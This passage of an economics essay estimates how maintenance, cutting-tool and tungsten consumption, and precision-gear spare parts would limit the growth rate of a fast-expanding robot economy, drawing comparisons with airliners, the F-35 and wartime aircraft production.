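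Fighter jets are a pessimistic comparison for robots, because a fighter spends most of its life parked and a squadron can often manage with half its jets. An owner who lost output every hour a machine was out of service, as airlines do, would pay for more mechanics and spares.

### Airliners and hours of use

An airline earns nothing from a grounded aircraft, and it competes with others that buy the same models and can use many of the same repair shops. If a single-aisle jet costs $50 million, flies 3,000 hours a year and needs $1,000 of maintenance per flight hour, its maintenance costs $3 million a year, or 6 per cent of its price, excluding fuel and pilots. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. At $700 an hour, the annual share would be about 4 per cent, and at $1,500 it would be 9 per cent.

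The airliner and the F-35 may cost a similar share of their price each year, but the airliner does far more work because a fighter flies only perhaps 200 hours a year.

| | Maintenance per year, share of price | Hours per year | Maintenance per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machinery, two shifts | 3% | 4,000 | 0.75% |
| Airliner (illustrative) | 6% | 3,000 | 2% |
| F-35 | 6% | 200 | 30% |

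A robot might work 8,760 hours a year. At the airliner's hourly rate, maintenance would cost 17.5 per cent of the robot's price each year. At the F-35's hourly rate it would cost about 260 per cent, so the owner would spend the price of a new robot on maintenance about every five months.

The 260 per cent figure can't be taken literally, because some costs don't depend on how much a jet flies. Jets corrode while parked, inspections fall due by the calendar, and depots stay open however little the squadrons fly. Flying an F-35 twice as much would not double its cost, but costs do rise with use. The estimated yearly cost of a Navy F-35C went up 47 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and GAO attributes part of the increase in the estimates to the services planning more flight hours.

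### How costs rise with age

An aircraft usually costs more to maintain as it gets older, but estimates of the increase vary widely. In 2001 CBO expected operating costs to rise by 1 to 3 per cent a year. Its 2018 study, as described in The National Interest's *Can the Air Force Afford All the Planes it Wants?*, found that in nine of thirteen Air Force fleets the cost of a flying hour had grown by 3 to 7 per cent a year after inflation. Over twenty years, costs rise by about four-fifths at 3 per cent a year and nearly quadruple at 7 per cent.

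These rates reflect more than wear. CBO analyst Derek Trunkey notes that studies using data from the 1990s found growth of 0 to 3 per cent a year from ageing, while those using data from the 2000s found more. Much of the difference seems to come from the Air Force's growing budget in the 2000s, since a service with more money spends more on every aircraft, old or new. An earlier CBO paper found no evidence that ageing equipment had driven the military's total spending on operation and maintenance.

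Airlines have less room for unnecessary spending. RAND's *The Maintenance Costs of Aging Aircraft* finds that airlines' maintenance cost per flight hour rises substantially when the manufacturer's warranty ends after a few years. The cost then rises about 3.5 per cent a year as aircraft age from six to twelve, or a little under a quarter in total, and hardly changes from twelve to twenty-five.

The warranty step is partly an accounting effect. While the warranty lasts, the manufacturer pays for repairs and presumably recovers the money in the price of the aircraft. An economy that builds its own machines has no outside manufacturer, so early repairs must come out of its own output. An estimate that gives young robots the low maintenance cost of an airliner under warranty leaves out those repairs.

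A young stock still needs less maintenance than an old one. If maintenance rises 5 per cent for each year of a machine's age, a stock that doubles every year needs only about 8 per cent more maintenance than if all its machines were new. A fleet that grows 3 per cent a year and keeps its aircraft for thirty years needs about double what it would if they were all new. Percentages from an old fleet would therefore overstate a young fleet's maintenance by almost a factor of two. The F-35 fleet is already young, so its figures don't need this correction.

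New designs can also be expensive to operate at first. According to Trunkey, cost analysts expect an aircraft's operating cost to fall early in its life, level off and rise again near the end. CBO finds that the F-35's costs per aircraft fell and have now stabilised. If engineers kept changing the design, a robot stock that doubled every year might never get past the costly early phase.

A fighter's design can affect its availability more than its age does. CBO's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* (2026) projects that American fighters will become less available up to 2040, even though they will be younger on average than in 2025, because more of them will be stealthy and hard to maintain. Availability can also fall for reasons other than heavy flying. CBO's *Availability and Use of the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet Fighter Aircraft* finds that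 ten-year-old Super Hornets flew four hours a month less than earlier Hornets did at the same age.

### Is a robot more like a jet or a lathe?

Several things inflate the military figures and would not apply to robots. A fighter pulls many times the force of gravity, and its coating has to stay smooth enough to hide it from radar. A failed part can kill the pilot, so mechanics replace parts and inspect structures long before most of them would fail. The Pentagon also has little bargaining power. Lockheed Martin holds much of the technical data for the F-35, and GAO reports that military mechanics can't fix some of the corrosion without the company's help. A robot economy that owned its designs would avoid this problem, and it could spread the cost of its depots over millions of identical machines instead of several hundred.

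Walking robots also share some of the features that make aircraft hard to maintain. Aircraft need frequent care largely because they have to be light, which leaves thin margins of strength, and a walking robot has the same constraint. A lathe can have bearings twice as large as it needs, but a robot with oversized bearings would need larger motors to lift them and a larger battery to run the motors. Hands are even harder to make durable, because many small moving parts have to fit into a small space. This is consistent with Figure's report that the forearm failed most often at the BMW plant. The F-35 program also struggles with having several configurations in service at once, each with its own parts and procedures. If robot designs improved every few months, they would have the same problem on a larger scale.

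Diagnosing a small fault could cost proportionally more on a robot than on a jet, because a mechanic's hour at $50 is a sixth of one per cent of the price of a $30,000 robot and a negligible share of the price of a $92 million jet. But a cheap machine with no one on board can run until it breaks, and its owner can replace the whole arm or scrap the body, whereas the Air Force has to find the fault. The airliner's hourly rate seems the better model for a humanoid, while the F-35 is a warning about what happens to availability when support lags behind production.

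### Doubling times at aircraft rates

The table shows what happens if the whole stock, including buildings, costs as much to maintain as each fleet, after also subtracting 8 per cent for depreciation. The gross rates are before any maintenance, so the table needs no adjustment for contractors.

| Maintenance at the rate of | Share of price per year | Net doubling time, gross 1 year | Net doubling time, gross 3 years |
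|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machinery | 3% | 1.2 years | 5.7 years |
| F-35 or airliner, per year | 6% | 1.3 years | 7.6 years |
| F-15EX, per year | 10% | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| Airliner, per hour, running non-stop | 17.5% | 1.6 years | never |
| F-35, per hour, running non-stop | 260% | never | never |

The aircraft percentages already include spare parts, so an analyst who uses them should not add a separate allowance for parts.

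Presses and buildings need far less maintenance than these rates imply, so the table gives an upper bound. The burden is much smaller if only the robots need this much maintenance. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, making robots with $30,000 bodies takes 1.4 per cent of output. With growth of 0.79 a year and a five-year average life, the robots in service are also worth about 1.4 per cent of a year's output. Maintaining them at the airliner's hourly rate would take only a quarter of one per cent of output, and at the F-35's hourly rate less than 4 per cent.

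If each robot body costs $300,000, both figures are about ten times larger. The airliner's rate would still be affordable, at 2.5 per cent of output, but the F-35's rate would take 37 per cent, as much as the economy spends on machinery and construction combined.

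## Counting cutting tools, dies, molds and other consumables

A factory's spending on drills hardly depends on the age of its machines, whereas an aircraft's repair bill depends partly on its age. A drill loses a little of its edge with every hole, so a new machine blunts drills about as fast as an old one doing the same work. Spending on cutting tools follows production rather than investment. In American Machinist's *Cutting Tool Shipments Up 32%, and Accelerating* (2026), the trade economist Christopher Chidzik says that in the expansion that began in 2021, tool shipments kept accelerating for 27 months after orders for new machines had started to shrink.

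Because consumables scale with output, they enter the growth equation as a share of the gross rate. If they take a share *c* of output, and *m* now covers only maintenance, then:

g = a(1 − c) − d − m

If *c* is 2 per cent, consumables lower the annual growth rate by 2.8 percentage points for a stock that could otherwise double in six months, and by 0.3 points for one that would need five years. Running the machines for twice as many hours doubles both the tools used and the output, so the share stays the same. Unlike depreciation, which can stop growth when the gross rate is low, consumables can't stop growth on their own.

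### Cutting speed and tool life

A cutting edge fails by breaking, by softening in the heat, or by gradual wear. Gaziantep University's lecture notes *Cutting-Tool Technology* (2024) describe an edge that wears quickly in its first few minutes, then steadily, then faster and faster until it fails. Factories usually replace the edge before then, after a set number of parts or minutes. Cutting speed affects wear more than the depth of the cut or the rate at which the tool advances, because a faster cut is hotter.

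The American engineer Frederick Taylor put this into an equation a little over a century ago:

V × Tⁿ = C

*V* is the cutting speed in metres per minute and *T* is the life of the edge in minutes. *C* is the speed at which an edge lasts one minute, and *n* depends mainly on the tool's material. When *n* is small, a slight increase in speed greatly shortens the tool's life.

*Machinery's Handbook*, a standard reference for machinists, calculates the cost of a milling cut at different speeds. Its figures imply an *n* of 0.15, a machine that costs about $50 an hour, and a tooling cost of about $5 each time the edges wear out. The last column below adds an assumed one minute of stoppage per tool change.

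| Speed, m/min | Tool life, minutes | Tooling cost per cut | Total cost per cut | Time per cut, with tool changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 1 | $0.487 | $0.569 | 11.7 seconds |
| 468 | 5 | $0.125 | $0.228 | 9.0 seconds |
| 421 | 10 | $0.069 | $0.185 | 9.1 seconds |
| 357 | 30 | $0.027 | $0.164 | 10.1 seconds |
| 321 | 60 | $0.015 | $0.167 | 11.1 seconds |
| 260 | 240 | $0.005 | $0.192 | 13.5 seconds |

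Cost is lowest at a cutting speed of 357 metres a minute, and output is highest at about 468. The higher speed gives 13 per cent more cuts per hour but uses more than four times as many tools per cut. Above 468, the machine spends so much time stopped for new edges that output falls.

The tool life that gives the highest output is (1/n − 1) times the minutes a tool change takes. For the lowest cost, a formula sheet from Purdue University (2014) first adds the price of the tool, converted into minutes of machine time, to the change time. In this example (1/n − 1) is about 5.6 and a change takes one minute, so the highest-output life is under six minutes. With the price of the edges included, a change costs as much as six minutes of machine time, so the lowest-cost life is about 33 minutes.

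An economy trying to double every year would run its cutting machines at the lowest-cost speed, with machine time priced by what the machine could otherwise earn. The highest-output speed would be right only if tools were free, and the economy has to make its tools out of the same output it wants to invest. Suppose a $300,000 machine runs all year in an economy growing at 0.6 a year, and the machine depreciates by 21 per cent. Its time costs about $28 an hour, and a $30,000 robot to tend it adds about $3. The total is less than today's $50, much of which pays for a human operator, so the best tool life rises to about 50 minutes and the machine should cut about 6 per cent slower than it does now.

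The exception is a machine that limits the output of the whole factory. If an hour of its time is worth $300, the best tool life drops to about ten minutes, with the machine running close to its highest-output speed. Such bottlenecks could be common early in a boom, when machine tools are scarce.

Faster tool changes also increase tool consumption, because they raise the cutting speed that maximizes output. An exercise in *Machining Economics Exercises* (El-Sherbeeny, 2016) supposes that a new holder reduces tool-changing time from 15 minutes to five. With an *n* of 0.125, the output-maximizing speed rises by 15 per cent and tool life at that speed falls from 105 minutes to 35. Robots that swapped tools quickly would get more from each machine, partly by wearing out more tools.

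These results depend on *n*, which varies with the tool material. If *n* were 0.25 in the milling example, the lowest-cost tool life would be 18 minutes instead of 33.

### Dies, molds, tips and linings

A stamping die is a pair of shaped steel blocks that press sheet metal into a panel, and an injection mold is a hollow block that a machine fills with molten plastic. The American plastics industry grades molds by how many cycles they should last, from under 500 for a prototype to a million or more for the best. The other figures below are rules of thumb from the relevant trades, and actual lifetimes can vary several-fold with the material and the care taken.

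| Item | Typical life or use | What that means in continuous work |
|---|---|---|
| Spot-welding tip | 1,000–2,000 welds on zinc-coated steel before re-cutting | 50–100 minutes, at a weld every 3 seconds |
| Stamping die | Hundreds of thousands to a few million strokes | 46 days for a million strokes, at 15 a minute |
| Best grade of injection mold | A million cycles or more | A year, at a part every 30 seconds |
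| Furnace and ladle linings | About 10 kg per tonne of steel | Rises with the amount of steel made |
| Steel balls for grinding ore | 0.5–1 kg per tonne of ore | Rises with the amount of rock crushed |

Welding tips cost little per car because they are small copper caps that last much longer when re-cut several times. Dies are expensive, but a long production run spreads their cost over many panels. A $500,000 set that lasts a million strokes adds 50 cents to each panel. If the carmaker changes the model after 200,000 panels, the same dies add $2.50. A robot economy would get the lower cost if it made enough robots of one design to wear out its dies. Redesigning the robots every few months would raise the cost per robot, because dies that still worked would be thrown away.

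Linings at roughly a dollar a kilogram add about $10 to the cost of a tonne of steel worth perhaps $800. Grinding balls seem just as cheap now, but copper production will use more of them as ore grades fall. Copper ore contains about 0.5 per cent copper today, so producing a tonne of copper requires crushing about 220 tonnes of rock, which wears away some 130 kilograms of steel balls. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the worst ores in use would contain 0.25 per cent once the economy was five times its present size. Each tonne of copper from those ores would use about 270 kilograms of balls, or more if the rock needed finer grinding.

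### What factories spend on cutting tools

American manufacturers bought $2.56 billion of cutting tools in 2025, according to *December 2025 US Cutting Tool Shipments Totaled $215M* (2026), a release from AMT, the machine-tool makers' trade association. That is about 0.1 per cent of manufacturing value added. The count may miss some suppliers, but doubling it would raise the share to only about 0.2 per cent.

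No official series gives the value of machining output, because most machining is done by firms that sell something else, such as engines or aircraft. Toolmakers often say that cutting tools are about 3 per cent of the cost of a machined part. If so, $2.56 billion of tools would imply about $85 billion of machining a year. Tooling is a much larger share of the cost in the milling example, 16 per cent at the lowest-cost speed and 55 per cent at the highest-output speed, because the example covers only the cutting, not the metal, setup or inspection.

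Tool spending looks far larger when compared with investment. American Machinist's *Cutting Tool Demand Up Nearly 30%* (2026) reports $2.32 billion of shipments in the first nine months of 2026. Orders for metalworking machines over the same months came to $5.76 billion, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September* (2026), so firms spent about 40 cents on tools for each dollar of new machines. The figure was about 47 cents a year earlier, and it fell because machine orders rose by 45 per cent while tool spending rose by 23 per cent. Like the ratio of repairs to new equipment, this ratio falls when investment booms, so it is a poor guide to an economy that doubles every year. It also leaves out the rest of machinery investment, which is many times larger than spending on metalworking machines.

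Price rises account for part of the growth in tool spending. By August, the dollar value of shipments was up 22.4 per cent on the year before, but Chidzik puts the increase at 12.5 per cent after removing inflation. Rising tungsten prices caused most of that inflation.

### Regrinding, recoating and recycling

A worn drill has lost very little of its material. The usual limit for wear on the side of the cutting edge is about half a millimetre, so a shop can grind back the tip and use the drill again. Most carbide tools have a hard coating, such as titanium nitride, a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Grinding removes it from the new edge, so the drill usually goes into a vacuum chamber for a fresh coat. If a new drill costs $100 and each regrind with coating costs $30, three regrinds give four tool lives for $190, or $47.50 each. A reground milling cutter is slightly narrower, so the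 machine's program has to allow for the difference.

Small replaceable cutting tips, called inserts, are usually not worth regrinding, so the operator turns them to use each corner and then scraps them. Recyclers can soak the scrap in molten zinc, which breaks up the cobalt that binds the carbide grains. They then boil off the zinc, leaving a powder ready to press into new tools. Other plants dissolve the scrap and refine the tungsten again from the start.

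Recycling meets a smaller share of demand when production is growing quickly. If use doubles every year and scrap takes six months to come back as new tools, the returning scrap comes from a time when use was only 71 per cent of today's. Even if recyclers recovered 90 per cent of it, mines would have to supply over a third of the tungsten, compared with a tenth in a steady economy. Less can be recycled from drill bits for mines and oil wells, because much of their carbide wears away into the rock.

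### Tungsten

Cemented carbide consists of tungsten carbide grains in a metal binder. *Tungsten*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Saloum 2026), reports that it takes about 60 per cent of the tungsten used in the United States. Mines produced about 85,000 tonnes of tungsten in 2025, 67,000 of them in China. China put export controls on some tungsten products in February 2025. The Rotterdam price of concentrate doubled during the year, while world mine output rose by only about 4 per cent, much of it from a new mine in Kazakhstan. Miningmx's *Munition metal tungsten surges amid China squeeze* cites a research firm's estimate that Chinese shipments of the restricted products fell by about 40 per cent in 2025, and says new supply from several other countries is at least two years away.

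Chinese and Western tungsten prices then diverged. Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple China's* (2026) gives the October 2026 price of ammonium paratungstate, the intermediate from which refiners make tungsten powder, as $278 a kilogram in Rotterdam and $74 in China. Until mid-2025, the Rotterdam price had averaged only 1.24 times the Chinese one. So the shortage outside China comes largely from trade rules. Western firms also have scrap but lack plants to process it. The United States decided in August 2026 to block exports of tungsten waste, as American Machinist's *Cautious Optimism Over Cutting Tool Orders* (2026) reports, but this helps little until someone builds those plants.

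Published tungsten prices are easy to misread because traders price the metal by the metric ton unit, which contains only 7.93 kilograms of tungsten. Indian Defense News' *China’s Tungsten Export Ban Drive Global Supply Race* (2026) gives a price of more than $3,000 "per metric tonne", but this almost certainly means per metric ton unit, because the article also gives a market price of about $230 a kilogram, or $230,000 a tonne.

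At $230 a kilogram, a year's mine output is worth about $20 billion, or roughly 0.02 per cent of world GDP. An economy could pay several times that price with little effect, so the danger is that factories can't get tools at any price. In April 2026 the head of Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, said French manufacturers had been working with old tools for nine months.

Under Taylor's equation, tools last longer at lower cutting speeds, so slower cutting can stretch the supply. In the milling example, cutting 10 per cent slower doubles edge life. Each cut then uses 44 per cent less tooling and costs only 2 per cent more, though the machine makes about 9 per cent fewer cuts an hour. With an *n* of 0.25, each cut would use 27 per cent less tooling. In USCTI's *May 2026 US Cutting Tool Shipments Totaled $239.8M* (2026), the toolmaking executive Jack Burley suggests that users look at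 how to make their tools last longer.

Slower cutting delays the tungsten limit but doesn't remove it. Known reserves are about 4.7 million tonnes, or 55 years of mining at the 2025 rate. If mine output doubled every year, they would last just over five years. Reserves grow as prices rise and geologists explore more, but ore grades may fall. *Houston, We Have A Tungsten Problem* (Prinsights, 2026), an investment newsletter, says average grades in China have fallen from above 0.5 per cent in the 2000s to about 0.3 per cent. Binder's survey of minerals that might limit growth doesn't cover tungsten. Ceramics and carbides of titanium, niobium or molybdenum could replace some tungsten, though Saloum notes that most of these substitutes reduce tungsten use rather than eliminate it. A robot economy would probably use less tungsten per part and recycle more of it, but in the first few years it might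 have to cut parts more slowly than its machines allow.

### What to subtract

Linings and grinding balls cost about 1 per cent of the value of the steel and copper they help to make, and cutting tools cost perhaps 3 per cent of the value of machined parts. Assembly uses far less. A reasonable guess is that consumables average 1 per cent of sales across the whole stock. American factories sell about $2.10 of goods for each dollar of value added, so consumables would cost about 2 per cent of value added, which would lower Forethought's gross rate of 0.48 by about one percentage point. A stock that did much more mining and machining might lose three percentage points.

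Any estimate that starts from value added already includes most of this deduction, because national accounts generally treat goods that a factory uses up within a year as purchased inputs and goods that last longer as investment.

| Item | Where national accounts usually put it | What to subtract from a rate based on value added |
|---|---|---|
| Bought cutting tools, welding tips, grinding balls, short-lived linings | Purchased inputs | Nothing more |
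| Dies, molds and furnace relinings that last over a year | Investment | Nothing beyond depreciation |
| Sharpening, tool changing and die repair by the factory's own staff | Wages, within value added | The cost of the robots that do it |

Only the in-house work is left to subtract. If it costs a third as much as the consumables, it subtracts 0.3 points, which lengthens the 1.87-year doubling time by less than a week. An analyst who starts from sales less materials and energy should subtract the full point. Adding the three points for maintenance gives four, compared with the illustrative six that the growth equation uses for the two combined.

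Dies could move from one row of the table to another if presses ran nonstop. A die that lasts several years in today's car plant might then last a couple of months, and the depreciation rate for metalworking machinery would be far too low for it. The die cost per panel would be the same or lower, so an analyst should charge dies by the part, like drills. Binder's model treats purchased inputs this way, keeping purchases per unit of output constant when factories run longer hours.

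## Supplying spare parts to a growing fleet

A robot's joint gears wear with use, as drills and dies do, but a robot missing one gear may not be able to work at all. So besides paying for replacement gears, the economy has to build gear factories big enough to supply old robots as well as new ones, and keep enough spares nearby.

These gears are precision reducers, which sit between a motor and a joint. A motor spins fast with little turning force, or torque. The reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy arm. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them, according to Denain and Rivière.

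### The parts multiplier

Suppose a gear lasts 6,000 hours. A robot that works round the clock wears it out in 0.68 years (about eight months). If the fleet doubles every year, the gears that fail today were made when factories produced 62 per cent as many as they do now. So 62 per cent of today's gears replace worn ones and 38 per cent go into new robots. The gear factories must be about 2.6 times as large as new robots alone would require.

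That ratio, the parts multiplier, is 1/(1 − 2^(−L/D)) for a part that lasts *L* years in a fleet that doubles every *D* years.

| Life of the part | Fleet doubles in 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.4 | 6.3 | 12 |
| 0.68 years | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 years | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

A part that lasts exactly one doubling time has a multiplier of two. Parts that last several doubling times need few replacements, so most of the replacement cost comes from a few short-lived parts. The next table shows this for an imaginary $30,000 robot in a fleet that doubles every year. The prices and part lifetimes are illustrative, and in this example owners replace worn parts instead of scrapping the robot.

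| Part | Price when new | Life | Spending on replacements per new robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gears | $5,000 | 0.68 years | $8,200 |
| Batteries and cables | $3,000 | 2 years | $1,000 |
| Motors and electronics | $12,000 | 5 years | $400 |
| Frame and the rest | $10,000 | 10 years | $10 |

Spending on replacement parts totals $9,600, about a third of the price of a new robot. Gears account for 85 per cent of that spending and a sixth of the robot's price. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, making robots takes 1.4 per cent of output, and replacement parts would take less than another 0.5 per cent.

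### What the catalogue ratings mean

The 6,000 hours comes from a real rating. Nabtesco's *Precision Reduction Gear RV*, the catalogue of a Japanese manufacturer, gives that life for every gear in its E series, but only at the rated torque and speed. For other conditions it uses this formula:

life = 6,000 hours × (rated speed ÷ average speed) × (rated torque ÷ average torque)^(10/3)

In the catalogue's example, a gear rated for 167 newton-metres at 15 turns a minute carries an average of 110 newton-metres at 12 turns a minute. Its calculated life is 29,981 hours, or 3.4 years of continuous running. With that life, replacements would take 9 per cent of gear output, and the multiplier would be 1.1 instead of 2.6.

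A rated life can also be much shorter than the average life. Harmonic Drive's *Reducer Catalog* covers strain wave gears, a compact type that suits wrists and fingers. It lists a rated life of 7,000 hours for the standard models, by which time one gear in ten has failed, and an average life of 35,000 hours. Assuming a smooth failure curve through those two points, replacements take about 18 per cent of gear output when the fleet doubles every year, a multiplier of 1.2.

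The 0.68-year gear life is therefore a harsh case, which assumes that every joint runs at full rated load day and night and that every gear fails on schedule. A real humanoid could still come close to it, since designers who want light limbs will choose small gears and load them heavily. In Harmonic Drive's sizing example, a gear carries about 9 per cent more than its rated torque, and one in ten such gears would fail within 7,610 hours even though they turn more slowly than their rated speed.

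Jolts can also damage the gear. In the same example, the gear can take 1,190 emergency stops before its flexible ring risks cracking from fatigue. A robot that caught itself from a stumble ten times a day would reach that limit in four months if each jolt were as hard as an emergency stop.

### Gears as the limit on robot numbers

Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the amount one robot needs. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful, and precision reducers would run out first. Factories make about two million cycloidal gears and three million planetary gears a year. The humanoid in their estimate uses four cycloidal and six planetary gears, so the supply of either type limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the 2025 output, if nobody else buys any gears.

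The comparison covers only the gears in new robots. If 62 per cent of cycloidal gears went to replacements, the cap would fall from 500,000 new humanoids a year to 190,000. At 18 per cent, it would fall to 410,000. Replacements take a smaller share when the fleet grows faster than assumed here. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months from a tiny base, so gear makers probably get few replacement orders today. The replacement share would rise as growth slowed.

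Fixed gear output also limits the size of the fleet, because replacements eventually use all of it. Two million gears a year, each lasting 0.68 years, keep about 1.4 million gears in service, enough for 340,000 robots with four each. If gears last 3.4 years, the limit is 1.7 million robots.

Gear output will grow. Denain and Rivière consider a doubling by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 reasonable minimums, and think a surge in demand could raise output ten- to thirtyfold. Gear makers work to micrometre tolerances but don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. A thirtyfold increase would supply 15 million new humanoids a year, or about 6 million in the harsh case. Both figures could be lower if hands need many more gears. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and an industry that copied it might need three or more times as many gears per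 robot.

### How many spares to hold

Even with enough gear factories, a robot stops if the right gear is in the wrong place. The basic rule for sizing a stock of spares is a multiplication:

parts on order = failures per machine per year × lead time in years × number of machines

If a thousand robots each wear out one gear a year and the factory takes six months to deliver a replacement, an average of 500 gears will be on order. A theorem that the Swedish telephone engineer Conny Palm proved in 1938 shows that if failures happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number on order follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of random events. The average number on order depends only on the failure rate and the average delivery time, however much individual delivery times vary.

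The typical variation in a Poisson count is the square root of its average. If an owner has 500 gears on order on average, that is about 22, so about 540 spares, counting those on order, will be enough 95 per cent of the time. A workshop with only ten robots has five gears on order on average and needs nine spares to be as sure of having enough. A hundred such workshops would need 900 spares in total, compared with about 540 in one shared store.

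A shared store is farther from the robots, though. In 1968 Craig Sherbrooke of RAND built METRIC, a model for the US Air Force that divides spares between local bases and a central depot, which repairs parts and resupplies the bases. A base that orders a part waits for shipping, plus any delay because the depot has run out. The model adds spares one at a time, choosing the part and location that give the largest reduction in expected unfilled requests per dollar. As a result, every base stocks plenty of cheap parts, while expensive ones mostly stay at the depot.

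METRIC assumes that the failure rate is steady and that repairs take the same time however busy the depot is. The first assumption fails in a fleet that doubles every year, because failures rise with the number of robots. If gears take six months to arrive and managers order one whenever one fails, the fleet will be 1.4 times as large when this week's order arrives, and the order will cover only 71 per cent of the failures in the week it arrives. To keep up, managers have to order 1.4 times as many gears as they use now. They have to order twice as many if the lead time is one year, and four times as many if it is two years.

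For the fleet of 1,000, nearly 600 gears should be on order instead of 500. The increase is modest, but a manager who kept replacing gears one for one would be about 420 short after a year, when the fleet had reached 2,000. If each missing gear stopped a robot, about a fifth of the fleet would be idle.

### When new machines and spares compete

Shortages also break METRIC's second assumption, because lead times lengthen as orders pile up. Airlines recently had this problem with Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, which powers at least 40 per cent of Airbus's best-selling A320neo family, according to Business Day's *Airbus seeks damages from Pratt & Whitney over engine delays, sources say* (2026). A manufacturing problem forced airlines to have engines inspected and repaired, and workshops couldn't keep up.

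*Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026), a study for the airlines' trade association, IATA, attributes the problems to immature designs and poor production quality, combined with an unprecedented increase in delivery targets for new aircraft. Fox (2026), IATA's director of flight operations, said in a speech that 648 aircraft, 28 per cent of all those with this engine, were on the ground in March 2025 waiting for workshops, spare engines or parts.

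Airbus wanted engines for new jets, while airlines wanted them for jets they already owned. Airbus accused Pratt & Whitney of promising too many engines and then diverting some to repair shops, and it blamed the shortfall for a cut in its production targets. Lufthansa's chief executive sided with the engine maker. In FlightGlobal's *Airbus unlikely to obtain more Leap engines*, Airbus's chief executive says the company may have to park finished aircraft without engines. The rival supplier, CFM, wouldn't deliver more engines in 2026 than it had agreed to, partly because it also had to support engines already in service.

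The shortage then eased unevenly. CAPA's *Global production of commercial turbofan engines* reports that the four largest makers together delivered over 25 per cent more engines in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, though Pratt & Whitney lagged. BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026) reports that airlines were returning grounded jets to service by August, but that costs were much harder to bring down. In November the head of Airbus's commercial aircraft business still said that engines "were coming in late" (CAPA, *Airbus outlines production plans for 2027 to 2029*, 2026).

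Much of this trouble came from defects, which growth didn't cause, but a supplier already stretched by new orders had little capacity left to deal with them. Airlines also made things worse for one another by stockpiling additional spares, which Fox values at $1.4 billion.

The load on workshops will keep rising after engine production levels off. AviationPros' *IATA Study Highlights Causes and Solutions for Engine MRO Bottlenecks* reports forecasts that deliveries of the two main engine types will rise from 2,000 in 2024 to about 3,700 a year in the 2030s and then hold steady. Workshop visits for CFM's engine are forecast to rise from 600–800 in 2025 to more than 5,000 by 2040, because engines delivered now come due for overhaul years later. An operator that planned for only this year's number of visits would build far too few workshops.

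The Second World War is a closer match for speed. Denain and Rivière estimate that American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the wartime build-up. In a fleet growing that fast, spares that take six months to arrive must be ordered at 1.7 times the quantity needed today. But President Roosevelt's target for 1942 was 60,000 complete aircraft, and spare engines and propellers competed with them for the same factories. Spares fell behind, and squadrons overseas stripped some planes to keep others flying. Nobody can say precisely how much the shortage reduced flying, because the same squadrons were short of mechanics and had many combat-damaged planes.

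For both jets and robots, there is a simple physical argument for supplying spares first. A new A320neo needs two engines, while a jet with one engine in the workshop needs only one to fly again. Likewise, a new humanoid needs four cycloidal gears, while a broken humanoid may need only one. So as long as gears are scarce, assembly lines should get only what is left after repairs, because each gear adds more working robots when used for a repair.

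Incentives don't always favour making spares. Engine makers have reason to supply them because they earn most of their income from repairs. But the managers of the F-35 fighter put new aircraft ahead of spares, and the wartime target encouraged factories to do the same. A robot economy that measured its success by the number of robots built would probably make the same mistake.

### Remedies

If ten robot designs each use a different gear, the pipeline of 500 splits into ten of 50, and the number of extra gears needed to cover bad luck rises from about 40 to 120. Sharing one gear avoids this, but a fault in it then affects every design. The Pratt & Whitney engine powers the A320neo, the smaller A220 and Embraer's newest jets, and some of each were grounded.

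**Printing parts on site.** A printer next to the robots could cut a lead time from six months to a week. The fleet of 1,000 would then need about 20 gears on order instead of nearly 600, and growth during the lead time would add only about 1 per cent to each order. Printing works for brackets, covers and housings, but it helps least with the parts that cause most of the demand, such as gears. Metal printers typically hold a shape to about a tenth of a millimetre, so a printed gear would still need the heat treatment and fine grinding that make gears slow to produce.

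A fast-growing fleet has few dead robots to strip for parts. If robots last five years and the fleet doubles every year, about 2 per cent of the fleet retires each year. Gears from those robots would meet about 2 per cent of the demand for replacement gears in the harsh case, or 15 per cent if gears last for the average life Harmonic Drive gives. All of them would be partly worn. Mechanics should also move each strain wave gear as a complete set, because the factory matches its three parts to one another.

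Shortages shrink this supply further. Airlines take spare parts from retired aircraft, but they retired fewer as they kept old jets flying. SunStar's *Global aviation supply chain crisis expected to cost $104B by 2030* cites Accenture's count of retirements, which fell from an average of 758 a year in 2015–2020 to 586 in 2021–2026. This probably made parts from retired aircraft scarcer when operators most wanted them.

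Under Nabtesco's formula, a gear that carries 10 per cent less torque lasts 42 per cent longer. In the harsh case, this lowers the multiplier from 2.6 to 2.0, so the same gear factories could support about 30 per cent more new robots. Lighter loads slightly reduce each robot's output but save scarce gears without a new factory, much as cutting metal more slowly saves tungsten.

Overbuilding the parts factories is the only remedy that meets the whole demand, and it looks affordable. American manufacturing uses about two dollars of capital for each dollar of value it adds in a year. At that ratio, making the extra $8,200 of gears per new robot takes about $16,000 of additional factory for each robot built per year. By comparison, a robot that earns $240,000 a year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, loses about $660 for each idle day, and a typical gear in the imaginary robot costs perhaps $250.

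The difficulty is that new factories take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If the fleet doubles every year, a plant started today must suit a fleet 1.7 times the current size if it opens in nine months, and four times the current size if it opens in two years. Investors may hesitate to build that far ahead of demand.

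Gear makers would be taking less risk than the builders of robot assembly plants. If growth stopped in the harsh case, existing robots would still wear out gears, so demand for gears would settle only about a fifth below its level during the boom. Demand for new robots with long-lived bodies would almost disappear.

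## Judging whether robots can do the repairs

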